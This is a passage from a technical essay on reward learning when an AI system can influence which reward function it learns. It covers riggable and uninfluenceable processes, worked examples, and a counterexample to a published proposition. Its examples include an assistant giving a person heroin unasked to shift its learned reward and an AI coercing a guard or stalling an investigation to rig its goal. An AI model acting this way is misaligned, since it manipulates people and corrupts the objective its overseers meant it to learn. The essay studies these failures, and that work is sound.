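Leaving those worlds out makes sense only if there is a correct reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a person whose reward function changes over time, partly because of what an AI system does. In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to do so, even if he comes to believe them, but if he did come to believe them, he would want it always to do so. Neither reward function is a mistaken guess about the other, and the formal model does not determine which should count.

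For such cases, Carroll and colleagues propose a standard called unambiguous desirability, under which a policy's average must be no lower than that of inaction under every reward function. The robot that asks its owner would fail, because it averages −½ under both functions and inaction averages 0. Failing the robot is wrong, since its owner has one settled wish, but the standard is easier to defend when the functions belong to the same person at different times and each deserves some weight. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too restrictive. In Bob's case, inaction may be the only policy that meets it.

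A different difficulty arises when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The environment alone then doesn't make either function correct, so there is no P(R | μ) from which to compute the conditional score. Sacrificing reward with certainty is still well defined, because its definition doesn't refer to a correct function. Suppose the child gives up a point to ask the mother. If someone later decides that her answer was the one to follow, the child has 9 under R_B, where asking the father would have given 10. If they decide it was the father's, the child has 0 under R_D instead of 1.

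## Why would a reward-maximising agent choose the worse policy?

A child who gives up that point has calculated correctly. The value formula scores each history by the reward function learnt on that history, so an agent may compare a score under one function with a score under another. If the agent's action determines which function applies, the worse action can get the higher score.

### Two actions and two functions

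Armstrong's 2018 post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, contains the smallest example. An agent acts once, taking either action a0 or action a1. The action alone determines which of two candidate reward functions, R0 or R1, the agent learns.

| | a0 | a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score under R0 | 2 | 3 |
| Score under R1 | 0 | 1 |
| Function the agent learns | R0 | R1 |
| Score that counts | 2 | 1 |

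Action a1 scores one point more than a0 under both R0 and R1. Each action leads to a single history, so taking a0 sacrifices reward with certainty. The agent takes a0 anyway because R0 applies only if it takes a0, and R1 only if it takes a1. It can therefore get 2 for a0 or 1 for a1, but never the table's 3 (a1 under R0) or 0 (a0 under R1).

The natural argument for a1 is that one of the two functions must be correct, and a1 is better under either. This argument is sound only if the action doesn't affect which function is correct. Decision theorists write that condition into the sure-thing principle, which covers arguments of this kind. The version in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, for example, applies only to events that are causally independent of the choice. The condition would hold if a fair coin tossed beforehand had picked the function. Then a0 would be worth ½ × 2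 + ½ × 0 = 1 and a1 would be worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, so the agent would take a1.

The agent's preference for a0 splits into two parts:

V(a0) − V(a1) = R0(a0) − R1(a1) = [R0(a0) − R0(a1)] + [R0(a1) − R1(a1)] = −1 + 2 = 1

The first bracket is the one point the agent loses by choosing a worse action under R0. The second is the change in reward when the action is held fixed and R0 counts instead of R1. This gains the agent two points, which more than offsets the loss.

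The same split works for policies that can produce many histories. Suppose π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to π, and write E_h for the expected reward function after history h, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities on h. Pair each history h′ of π′ with each history h of π:

V(π′) − V(π) = Σ P(h′ | π′, ξ) × P(h | π, ξ) × { [E_h′(h′) − E_h′(h)] + [E_h′(h) − E_h(h)] }

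where the sum runs over all the pairs. The first bracket is negative for every pair, because E_h′ is an average of candidates that all score h′ below h. The agent can therefore prefer π′ only if the second bracket, the effect of changing the function, is positive on average and outweighs the first.

The agent in effect maximises a single fixed function that gives 2 to a0 and 1 to a1. No weighted average of R0 and R1 ranks the actions in this order, because with weight w on R0, a0 gets 2w and a1 gets 2w + 1. The agent is therefore not pursuing any compromise between the two candidates. Still, there is nothing odd about the fixed function itself, and an agent built with only that function would be right to take a0. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the fixed function alone whether a learning process is riggable, so they ask whether the learning process is bad rather than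 whether the agent's behaviour is flawed.

### What the child would pay

Suppose the child who loses a point by asking its mother knows that she will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It compares 9 under R_B with 1 under R_D and asks her, and the split is

9 − 1 = [9 − 10] + [10 − 1] = −1 + 9 = 8

The child loses one point under R_B by asking the mother, and gains nine because R_B counts instead of R_D.

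The penalty could be much larger. If it is c points for asking the mother, the child gets 10 − c from her and 1 from the father, so it asks her whenever c is below 9. With a penalty of 8.9, it gets 1.1 points under R_B instead of the 10 it would have got by asking the father, and −7.9 under R_D instead of 1. The child loses 8.9 points under each function to gain 0.1 in the score it maximises.

The child doesn't need to be certain of the answers either. Let p be the probability that the mother says "banker" and q the probability that the father does. The expected reward is 1 + 9p − c for asking her and 1 + 9q for asking him, so the child asks her whenever c is below 9 × (p − q). If she is 60% likely to say "banker" and he is 50% likely to, the child will give up as much as 0.9 points to ask her. The sacrifice is still certain, because the child loses c whatever she answers. If the two probabilities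 are equal, the child will give up nothing to ask her.

In a small grid, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that gives up reward to hear an answer it can already predict. It does this because the learning process assigns reward functions to histories. A child who knows what its mother would say but hasn't asked her has not yet produced the history MB, and only that history makes R_B count.

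An agent can also have an incentive to change its reward function when doing so sacrifices nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates incentives for reward influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with a policy of inaction. Suppose the child would ask its father by default, and treat this as inaction. If asking the mother carries no penalty, the only optimal policy is to ask her, which changes the function from R_D to R_B. This meets the definition, but the first part of the split is zero because the two choices earn the same reward under each function. A sacrifice occurs only if changing the function also lowers reward under every candidate.

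### A drug given without asking

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Armstrong's example strange and replied to *Why we want unbiased learning processes* with a less abstract one. In it, an assistant can give a person heroin or first ask whether it should. The designers have tried to make it ask by allowing only reward functions under which asking about an action scores higher than doing it.

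If the assistant gives the drug, it sees the person's look of ecstasy and learns a function that gives 5 for the drug and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a function that gives −1 for the drug and 1 for asking. Asking is two points better under both functions. But the assistant compares 5 with 1, and gives the drug without asking:

5 − 1 = [5 − 7] + [7 − 1] = −2 + 6 = 4

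The designers' rule controls only the first bracket. It guarantees that giving the drug without asking loses two points under whichever function the assistant learns, but the person's reaction to the drug adds six points. With a bonus of b points for asking, the two functions would give 5 + b and −1 + b for asking. The assistant would ask only if −1 + b were greater than 5, so the bonus would have to be more than 6. To choose a large enough bonus, the designers would need to know in advance how strongly a drugged person's reaction could change the function.

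Shah attributed the strangeness to the agent knowing how it will update depending on what it does. He thought the problem would remain if the agent had only probabilistic beliefs about this. The example of the child who gives up as much as 0.9 points for a slightly better chance of hearing "banker" supports this view.

Shah also asked whether the agent could choose its action using its current estimate of the reward function and update only after seeing the result. Suppose the assistant starts by giving each function probability ½. Giving the drug then scores ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2, and asking scores ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, so it asks. The second part of the split disappears because the same function scores both options. Armstrong replied that the current estimate depends on the agent's own actions too. This method can also leave the agent with no reason to ask, as in the examples of the cakes and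 the deaths. Shah's assistant asks only because every function already favours asking.

### Comparing scores across functions

The second part of the split subtracts a score under one reward function from a score under another. The result depends on each function's zero point, even though that zero point doesn't affect any choice made under that function alone.

Take the two-action example and subtract 2 from R0 everywhere. R0 now gives 0 to a0 and 1 to a1, and it still prefers a1 by one point. Since it has shifted every history by the same amount, it also ranks all random mixtures of the two actions as before. R1 has not changed. But the agent now compares 0 with 1, and takes a1:

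R0(a0) − R1(a1) = [0 − 1] + [1 − 1] = −1 + 0 = −1

Action a0 is still worse under both functions, but the agent no longer has a reason to choose it. Subtracting any amount greater than 1 would have been enough. Changing the unit of one function can have the same effect. If R1 is three times as large, it gives 0 and 3, and the agent compares 2 with 3. Adding the same amount to both functions does not change the result of the comparison.

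We therefore can't tell whether an agent will sacrifice reward just from how each candidate reward function ranks its options. The child gives up reward to ask its mother because R_B gives 10 and R_D gives 1. Suppose someone subtracts 9 from R_B. That leaves R_B's ranking unchanged, but both functions now give 1 before the penalty, so the child won't give up any reward to hear either answer.

Sometimes designers cannot fix this problem by aligning the scales, whatever constants they choose. Suppose the agent sees a green or a red light before it acts. The learning rule is unchanged, so a0 leads to R0 and a1 leads to R1.

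| | a0 under R0 | a1 under R0 | a0 under R1 | a1 under R1 | Scores that count | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, original R0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 1 | a0, worse under both |
| Red, original R0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 and 2 | a0, better under both |
| Green, R0 minus 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | a1, better under both |
| Red, R0 minus 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | a1, worse under both |

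Subtracting less than 1 leaves the sacrifice after a green light in place, while subtracting more than 1 removes it but creates one after a red light. Subtracting exactly 1 makes the agent indifferent after both lights, so it may still choose the worse action.

Some decision rules avoid this difficulty by not comparing scores across functions in this way. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to imitate an expert when several reward functions fit the expert's demonstrations. They use minimax regret and prove that subtracting a constant from each function, even a different constant for each, doesn't change the recommended policy. The constant cancels because regret is the difference between two scores under the same function. In the two-action example, a0 has a regret of 1 and a1 has a regret of 0 under both functions, before and after the subtraction,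 so the rule selects a1.

Minimax regret works against an agent that needs to learn, if one computes regret from the plain averages. The robot that asks whether to cook or wash averages −½ under each reward function, while the best policy for that function averages 1, so its largest regret is 1.5. Doing nothing has a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret would rank it above asking.

### Total dominance

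Choosing a0 pays only because its score of 2 under R0 exceeds a1's score of 1 under R1. If the worse policy had no score as high as any score of the better one, even under different functions, changing the function could not help it. Say that π **totally dominates** π′ if

R(h) > R*(h′)

for all candidate functions R and R*, every history h that π might produce and every history h′ that π′ might produce. The definition of sacrificing reward with certainty requires this only where R and R* are the same function.

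No learning process with these candidate reward functions can make the agent prefer π′. Let c be a number between the highest score of π′ and the lowest score of π. Whatever probabilities the process assigns, the resulting score is below c on every history of π′ and above c on every history of π, so V(π′) < c < V(π).

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) uses the term for policies that face an unknown environment, and Zhou and Li extend it to sets of reward functions. Both works compare policies by their average scores, and the weights on the environments or reward functions may depend on the policy. Averages are not enough when an agent's reward function depends on the history. The idle robot totally dominates the one that asks if they are compared by averages, even though asking has the higher value. The proof above therefore requires the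 scores of individual histories.

The 2020 paper also proves a converse in its own setting. If a ranking of deterministic policies never puts a totally dominated policy above the one that dominates it, and ties policies with the same fixed outcome, then some choice of policy-dependent weights produces exactly that ranking. So if two policies have different outcomes and neither totally dominates the other, suitable weights can rank either one above the other.

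When the action fixes the reward function, there are four ways to assign R0 or R1 to the two actions. In the original example, the rewards for a0 and a1 would be 2 and 3, 2 and 1, 0 and 3, or 0 and 1. The agent takes a0 only in the second case, which is the one Armstrong chose. Subtracting 2 from R0 makes both functions give 0 to a0 and 1 to a1, so a1 totally dominates a0 and the agent takes a1 under all four assignments.

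In the other two examples, the limit is also the point where the worse action's best score equals the better action's worst score. Once the penalty c for asking the mother exceeds 9 points, her best score, 10 − c, is below 1, the father's worst. Once the bonus for asking about the drug exceeds 6, the worst score for asking is above 5, the best score for giving the drug without asking. Up to those limits, the agent chooses the worse action because the learning process pairs that action with its most favourable reward function and the better action with its least favourable one.

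This kind of protection depends on every candidate reward function. With a bonus of 7, asking about the drug scores at least 6 and giving it scores at most 5. The designers might later add a function that gives 20 for the drug and 27 for asking. If an even happier reaction would lead the assistant to learn that function, the assistant will compare 20 for giving the drug with 6 for asking, and give the drug.

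## Which learning processes never sacrifice reward with certainty?

The extra function would do no harm if the assistant could not make it more likely. An agent that cannot change its probability of learning each candidate function never sacrifices reward with certainty, regardless of how the functions' scores compare. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit an agent's influence over what it learns, "uninfluenceable" and "unriggable". Every uninfluenceable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They claim the same for every unriggable process, but their proof has a gap, and the claim fails for some sets of four reward functions.

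### Learning a fact about the environment

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the agent learns about the reward functions only by learning which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a probability P(R | μ) that R is correct in environment μ, as for the conditional scores, such that on every complete history h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The last factor is the agent's belief about the environment after h. The agent's actions affect which history occurs, and therefore how much it finds out, but they don't affect P(R | μ).

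A child who knows that its parents always agree has such a process. Suppose μ_BB and μ_DD each have probability ½. Then the correct reward function is R_B in μ_BB and R_D in μ_DD, and the child can learn which environment it is in by asking either parent.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's model of reward tampering uses a similar idea. Their agent learns about a user's reward function from the data it receives, and that function scores the states it receives. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) matches this model to the one with histories and learning processes. To the agent, the user's reward function is essentially one more unknown part of the environment.

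In a comment quoted in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah argued that rigging what it learns cannot be optimal for an agent in an assistance game, because an optimal agent must treat what it observes as evidence about the human's true reward function. The post replies that the problems remain until someone works out what human preferences are. The designer of an assistance game has to assume some link between the human's behaviour and the true reward function, and the agent will learn whatever that link implies.

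It can be hard to tell from an informal description whether a process is uninfluenceable. In an example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI wants to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Suppose the AI immediately asks a guard picked at random and takes the answer as true. This is a proper learning process, though it looks careless, as long as the AI can't control which guard is picked and so can't steer the answer.

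Now suppose the AI first works out which guard is truthful, and adopts that guard's answer only once it is sure. The AI can then control whether it ever becomes sure. If it expects the truthful guard to say "cake", and death is easier to produce, it gains by never finishing the investigation. A powerful AI might also take control of the guard and force it to say "death" before adopting its answer.

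### Keeping the average fixed

Under an uninfluenceable process, no policy can change the overall probability of learning a given function. An agent that updates by Bayes's rule may become more or less confident that it is in μ, but its updated probabilities, averaged over everything it might observe, always equal its prior probability for μ. Averaging the formula above over the histories that a policy π can produce therefore gives

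Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) × P(R | μ)

The policy does not appear on the right-hand side. The same holds from any later history h_m, with the agent's beliefs at that point in place of the prior.

**Unriggable** is a weaker property, which concerns only E_h, the expected reward function after history h. A learning process is unriggable if, from every history h_m that can occur, the average

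Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × E_h

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. This sum is itself a reward function, because adding and averaging reward functions produces another reward function.

An unriggable process therefore has a well-defined expected reward function partway through a run, before the agent has chosen its remaining actions. The next observation may raise or lower the expected reward for any history, but the expected change is zero whatever action the agent takes. *Learning and manipulating learning* calls this conservation of expected evidence. If a coin toss decides the reward function, looking at the coin makes the agent certain of the function without changing the average reward function, whereas turning the coin over changes that average.

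The child's process is unriggable if it considers all four environments equally likely. Whichever parent it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "banker", so the average function is ½R_B + ½R_D. But the process is not uninfluenceable, because in μ_BD, where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the answer depends on which parent the child asks.

If the mother says "banker", the child is certain of R_B but could be in either μ_BB or μ_BD, so both environments must give R_B probability 1. If the father says "doctor", the child is certain of R_D but could be in either μ_BD or μ_DD, so both of these must give R_D probability 1. But μ_BD cannot give probability 1 to both R_B and R_D.

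In a comment on Armstrong's comparison of the two models, Ryan Carey likened the two properties to two kinds of treatment effect. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, though it affects every patient. Likewise, asking the mother instead of the father changes the reward function from R_D to R_B in μ_BD and from R_B to R_D in μ_DB. These changes cancel when the two environments are equally likely. If the parents always agree, the choice of parent has no effect in any environment.

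The following table adds the one-point penalty for asking the mother.

| What the child believes | Chance of R_B if it asks the mother | Chance of R_B if it asks the father | Learning process | Whom it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents always agree, with even odds on the answer | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable and unriggable | Father |
| All four environments are equally likely | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but not uninfluenceable | Father |
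| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable | Mother |

More generally, the chance of hearing "banker" is P(μ_BB) + P(μ_BD) from the mother and P(μ_BB) + P(μ_DB) from the father. The child's process is unriggable exactly when μ_BD and μ_DB are equally likely. It is uninfluenceable only when both have probability zero.

An older post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, describes another process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. An agent can either wait for a human to confirm which of two reward functions is correct or choose one at random, and both functions are equally likely either way. If both methods count as learning, the agent can't favour either function on average, but it may choose at random because the human is slow. If only the human's answer counts, the process is uninfluenceable. An unriggable process can therefore allow behaviour that a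 designer would not want, even if it never leads to a sacrifice.

### Why fixed probabilities prevent a sacrifice

Suppose policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to policy π from some history h_m that the agent can reach, and no policy can change the probability q(R) of learning each candidate reward function R from that point. For each R, take a threshold g(R) between the scores of π′ and those of π, as in the earlier proof about averages.

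In the value formula for π, now taken from h_m onwards, every R(h) is greater than g(R), so replacing each R(h) with g(R) makes the total smaller. The thresholds do not depend on the history, which means that the new total is simply the sum of g(R), weighted by the overall probability of learning each R:

V(π) > Σ_R q(R) × g(R)

For π′, every score is below its threshold, so the inequality is reversed. The probabilities q(R) are the same by assumption, and therefore

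V(π′) < Σ_R q(R) × g(R) < V(π)

An agent that follows π′ from h_m could raise its value by switching to π. A policy that maximises value therefore never sacrifices reward with certainty.

For the child whose parents always agree, with the one-point penalty and the earlier thresholds of 9.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 5. Asking the father is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, and asking the mother is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5. If banking were worth a million points instead of ten, the child would still ask the father, because it would have the same chance of that million with either parent.

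Every uninfluenceable process keeps the probabilities fixed, so this proof covers all of them. It doesn't rule out policies with merely lower averages, such as the robot's policy of asking whether to cook or wash.

### A gap in Proposition 6

Proposition 6 of the 2020 paper makes the same claim for every unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues also prove it with thresholds, but an unriggable process fixes only the average function, not the probability of each candidate. They therefore need a threshold for averages of functions as well. Their proof extends g linearly, so that the threshold for a mixture is the same mixture of the individual thresholds:

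g(½R₁ + ½R₂) = ½g(R₁) + ½g(R₂)

This works for any one mixture. π's worst possible score under the mixture is at least the average of its worst scores under R₁ and R₂, which is above the average of the two thresholds. Similarly, the best possible score of π′ under the mixture is below the average of the two thresholds.

The proof then replaces the score on each history with the threshold g(E_h). If g is linear, the average of these thresholds equals the threshold of the average function, and the average function is the same for both policies. This would again put V(π′) below the threshold and V(π) above it.

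But two different mixtures can be the same function. If ½A + ½B equals ½C + ½D, the linear rule gives that function two thresholds, one calculated from A and B and the other from C and D. The proof does not show that these thresholds are equal.

The following counterexample is calculated from the paper's definitions but does not appear in the paper. An agent takes one action, a or a′. It then sees observation o or o′, each with probability ½ whichever action it took. Each of the four possible histories leads to a different reward function.

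| History | Score under A | Score under B | Score under C | Score under D | Function the agent learns | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ao | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | A | 1 |
| ao′ | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | B | 1 |
| a′o | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | C | 2 |
| a′o′ | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | D | 2 |

In row order, the scores are A = (1, 5, 0, 0), B = (5, 1, 0, 0), C = (3, 3, 2, −2) and D = (3, 3, −2, 2). Action a leads to A or B with even odds, and action a′ leads to C or D with even odds, so both have the average function (3, 3, 0, 0). Choosing between the actions at random gives the same average, and the agent makes no choices after this single step, so the process is unriggable.

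Action a earns 1 point whatever the agent observes, and a′ earns 2, so the agent takes a′. Yet a′ sacrifices reward with certainty to a:

- Under A and under B, a scores at least 1 and a′ scores 0.
- Under C and under D, a scores 3 and a′ scores at most 2.

The thresholds for A and B must lie between 0 and 1, and those for C and D between 2 and 3. A linear g would therefore have to give (3, 3, 0, 0) a threshold both below 1 and above 2, which is impossible.

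The average function scores a at 3 and a′ at 0, but the agent is always scored by the function it learns. After a, it learns whichever function gives the lower score to the history that has just occurred, which is A or B, so a earns 1. After a′, it learns whichever function gives the higher score, which is C or D, so a′ earns 2. Under C or D, a would have earned 3, so the agent loses one point by choosing a′. It gains two points from learning C or D instead of A or B, because they score a at 3 rather than 1. Keeping the average function fixed does not prevent this, because an action's value also depends on which function the agent learns after each history.

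The agent's incentive to make this sacrifice can be arbitrarily large. For any k > 2, take A = (1, 2k − 1, 0, 0), B = (2k − 1, 1, 0, 0), C = (k, k, k − 1, 1 − k) and D = (k, k, 1 − k, k − 1). Both actions then have the average function (k, k, 0, 0), and a still beats a′ with certainty under all four functions. The agent earns 1 from a and k − 1 from a′, which is 100 when k = 101.

### When the proposition holds

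The paper's proof works if the candidates are **affinely independent**, meaning that no candidate equals a weighted sum of the others with weights (possibly negative) that add up to 1. The average function then determines the probability of every candidate, which is why the proof works in this case. The four functions in the counterexample fail this condition, because A = C + D − B.

Any two distinct functions are affinely independent, so Proposition 6 holds for every version of the child's problem with R_B and R_D. It also holds for any three functions, so a counterexample needs at least four candidates. If three distinct functions are not affinely independent, they lie on a line, and one is a weighted average of the other two, with positive weights. Its threshold can be the same weighted average of their thresholds, so the linear rule never gives conflicting results.

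"Unriggable" may have been meant to require that the probability of each reward function is fixed, and parts of the paper suggest this reading. The definition requires a condition to hold for every reward function R, but the expression that follows is an average that doesn't single out any particular R. The proof of another result in the appendix also treats the individual probabilities as fixed. Proposition 6 would be true under this stronger definition. But the paper's algebraic method for making a process unriggable would not always meet it, because the method preserves only the average reward function.

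The published record contains no correction. In the conference version, Armstrong and colleagues state the proposition in the same form and refer readers to the longer version for the proof. The conference version's proceedings page lists no erratum. In a long critical comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, the commenter questions whether uninfluenceable processes prevent an agent from manipulating people, but doesn't mention this problem. The gap also affects the paper's theorem about riggable processes, half of which relies on Proposition 6.

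### Unriggable processes and their counterparts

The counterexample does not affect Theorem 4 of the paper. Under that theorem, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function on every complete history. The two processes give every policy the same value, so the same policies are optimal for both. Constructing the counterpart may require changing the set of environments and the prior, but the agent's predictions about what it will observe stay the same.

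For a single step, the construction starts with a list of environments, each of which fixes the observation that would follow every action. It gives each environment one reward function, calculated as follows:

1. Start with the expected reward function before the agent acts, E₀.
2. For each available action, find the observation that this environment would produce, and the expected reward function E_h that would result.
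3. Add all the differences E_h − E₀ to E₀.

The new prior treats the observations that would follow different actions as independent. When the agent takes an action, it learns the difference for that action but nothing about the differences for the other actions, which average to zero because the original process is unriggable. Its expected reward function is therefore the sum of E₀ and the difference it has learned. This sum is E_h, as in the original process. For longer runs, Armstrong and colleagues repeat the construction step by step.

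When all four of the child's environments are equally likely, E₀ is ½R_B + ½R_D. Each parent who would say "banker" adds ½R_B − ½R_D, and each parent who would say "doctor" subtracts the same amount. The last column uses the usual constants, 10 for R_B and 1 for R_D.

| Environment | Reward function in the counterpart | Score |
|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | 3/2 R_B − ½R_D | 14.5 |
| μ_BD | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
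| μ_DB | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DD | 3/2 R_D − ½R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the child could be in μ_BB or μ_BD. Their reward functions average to R_B and their scores average to 10, as before. If the father says "doctor", the scores 5.5 and −3.5 average to 1. The environment now determines which reward function is correct, although the child cannot identify it from a single answer.

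The counterpart is not unique. Another one in the paper assigns 2R_B to μ_BB, 2R_D to μ_DD, and zero to the two environments where the parents disagree, and it gives the same averages after each answer.

Sometimes the original environments are not enough. In a variant by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents write down their answers, and the child chooses a parent, then sees both answers but adopts only the chosen parent's. All four pairs of answers are equally likely. At the end the child knows which environment it is in. But in μ_BD it learns R_B if it chose the mother and R_D if it chose the father, so that environment cannot be assigned a single reward function.

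The theorem avoids this problem by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Four pairs of answers could appear after choosing the mother and four after choosing the father, which makes sixteen environments, each with probability 1/16. The effects of the impossible environments cancel out, so the child expects the same observations as before. But seeing both answers no longer identifies the environment, because the child does not know what it would have seen after the other choice.

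### One cause behind both answers

A different counterpart keeps R_B and R_D as the only candidate reward functions. In it, a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks, so either parent would give the ghost's answer. There are only two environments, one in which the ghost favours banking and one in which it favours medicine. Each has its own correct reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable.

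If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child has the same chance of hearing each answer as it had when the parents answered independently and each was equally likely to name either career. The child asks only one parent, so it cannot tell from what it observes whether there is a ghost.

A similar construction works for any process in which no policy can change the probability of learning each function, over any number of steps. Suppose something in the environment selects a function R before the run, using the agent's starting probabilities. Whenever the agent acts after a history h, multiply the ordinary probability of each observation by

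P(R after the observation) / P(R after h)

where these are the agent's running estimates. The adjusted probabilities add up to 1, because the expected estimate after the observation equals the present one. By Bayes's rule, an agent in this environment that sees a complete history h ends up with exactly the probabilities P(R | h, ρ) of the original process. In the child's case, selecting R_B doubles the chance of "banker" from ½ to 1 for both parents, which is what the ghost does.

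This construction is impossible with the four functions in the counterexample. The agent always learns A or B after action a, and C or D after a′, so no function selected in advance could be the one it learns whichever action it takes. The counterpart from Theorem 4 exists only because it uses different candidate functions.

### What new information does

The child cannot tell the ghost from two independent parents by asking, but further information affects the two arrangements differently. Suppose the parents' answers are independent, and the child finds its mother's diary before asking anyone. The diary makes it 80% likely that she will say "banker", while the father is still 50% likely to say it. The child can now make R_B more likely by asking its mother. By the earlier calculation, it will give up to 9 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 2.7 points to ask her.

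If the ghost controls both answers and the child finds the ghost's diary, the chance of answering "banker" rises to 80% for both parents. The child still has no reason to give up reward to get one parent's answer rather than the other's. The two chances stay equal because they depend on the same fact, whereas with independent parents they were equal only because the child happened to know equally little about each.

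If the child could find the mother's diary during the run, the process would have been riggable from the start. In an unriggable process, the average function must be independent of the policy after every history that can occur, including those in which the child has read the diary. A designer who wants an unriggable but influenceable process must therefore exclude all information that would make the average depend on the policy. A small dependence creates only a small incentive, however. If the diary raised the mother's chance to 51%, the child would give up at most 0.09 points.

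### The same behaviour under other candidates

In the four-function case, the construction in Theorem 4 assigns one reward function to each combination of observations that could follow the two actions. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Observation that would follow a | Observation that would follow a′ | Reward function | Score for a | Score for a′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | o | (1, 5, 2, −2) | 1 | 2 |
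| o | o′ | (1, 5, −2, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| o′ | o | (5, 1, 2, −2) | 1 | 2 |
| o′ | o′ | (5, 1, −2, 2) | 1 | 2 |

If the agent takes a and sees o, it could be in either of the first two environments. The average of their reward functions is (1, 5, 0, 0), which is A. The other three histories lead to B, C and D in the same way. The agent still earns 1 from a and 2 from a′, so it still takes a′.

This time a′ does not sacrifice reward with certainty. Under (1, 5, 2, −2), for example, a can score as little as 1, and a′ can score 2. In every environment, a′ scores one point more than a under the function that is correct there. Action a has the higher plain average under every function, 3 against 0, but those averages include the environments in which the function is incorrect.

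An observer would see the two agents make the same choices and receive the same observations and rewards. Whether a′ counts as a sacrifice depends on which functions the designers list as candidates. If A, B, C and D are goals that somebody might really have, a′ is worse for all of them, but if they are only averages over the four functions in the table, a′ is better in every case.

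## Does every riggable learning process sacrifice reward?

Not every riggable learning process sacrifices reward. A child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" has a riggable learning process, but it gives up nothing by asking its mother as long as asking her carries no penalty.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a weaker link between rigging and sacrifice in their Theorem 7. A learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. In his 2018 post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Armstrong had claimed only that an agent with a biased process "can sometimes" follow dominated policies. The 2020 theorem covers every riggable process, but it guarantees sacrifice only under some relabelling of the rewards. The paper's heading for the theorem, "No sacrifice ⟺ unriggable",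 overstates the result by leaving out the relabelling.

### What a relabelling changes

A **relabelling** σ replaces each reward function R with another one, σ(R), and leaves the rest of the learning process alone. If the agent used to learn R with probability 0.7 after some history, it now learns σ(R) with probability 0.7 after that history. The map must preserve weighted averages, which means that for all functions R and R′ and every number q

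σ((1 − q)R + qR′) = (1 − q)σ(R) + qσ(R′)

In a simple case, R_B and R_D are swapped, so a child that hears "banker" adopts R_D. One of Armstrong's two posts titled *Reward function learning* has a similar example, in which a robot learns what an adult wants and then does the opposite. That process is uninfluenceable, as is the one in which the robot obeys.

An agent that gives R₁ and R₂ probability ½ each, and expects to learn nothing more about them, acts exactly like an agent with the single reward function ½R₁ + ½R₂, as *Probabilities, weights, sums* explains. The condition on averages requires a relabelling to keep these two agents equivalent. If the average reward function is the same for every policy before the relabelling, it is therefore the same for every policy afterwards, so a relabelling can't make an unriggable process riggable.

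A map without this condition could make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose an agent learns reward function A or B with equal probability if it looks at a coin, and learns C = ½A + ½B if it doesn't look. This process is unriggable. But if someone kept A and B and replaced C with a function that gives every history a million points, the agent could get the million points by not looking.

When the candidates are affinely independent, however, the condition doesn't restrict what they can become. R_B and R_D can turn into any two reward functions, including ones that rank the histories in a completely different order. The word "relabelling" understates how much can change, because only the label the agent learns after each history stays the same.

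### Constructing the sacrifice

For any riggable process, Armstrong and colleagues build a relabelling that produces a sacrifice. It takes three steps.

1. Find the longest history h_m that can occur and from which the agent's choices still affect the average reward function. Once the agent has taken its next action and seen the result, it has no influence left, so its influence must lie in that action. There are therefore two actions, a and a′, that lead to different average functions. Call these averages R₁ for a and R₂ for a′.
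2. Take all reward functions of one narrow type. Each gives some number t to every complete history in which the agent takes a at h_m, t + 1 to every complete history in which it takes a′ there, and 0 to all the rest.
3. Choose a relabelling that turns every candidate into a function of this type, with t = 1 for R₁ and t = −1 for R₂.

The third step is always possible. R₁ and R₂ are different functions, so they give different scores to at least one complete history k. The rule

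t(R) = −1 + 2 × [R(k) − R₂(k)] / [R₁(k) − R₂(k)]

gives the two required values and preserves weighted averages.

After the relabelling, an agent that takes a at h_m ends up with the average function σ(R₁) whatever it does later, and scores 1. If it takes a′, it gets σ(R₂) and scores −1 + 1 = 0. Everything else also scores 0. The optimal policy therefore makes h_m as likely as possible and then takes a. Yet a′ scores exactly one point more than a under every relabelled candidate, so on h_m the policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

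### The two parents, relabelled

For the child who knows both answers, h_m is the empty history, since the only choice comes at the start. Asking the mother is a and leads to R_B, and asking the father is a′ and leads to R_D. The construction produces these scores:

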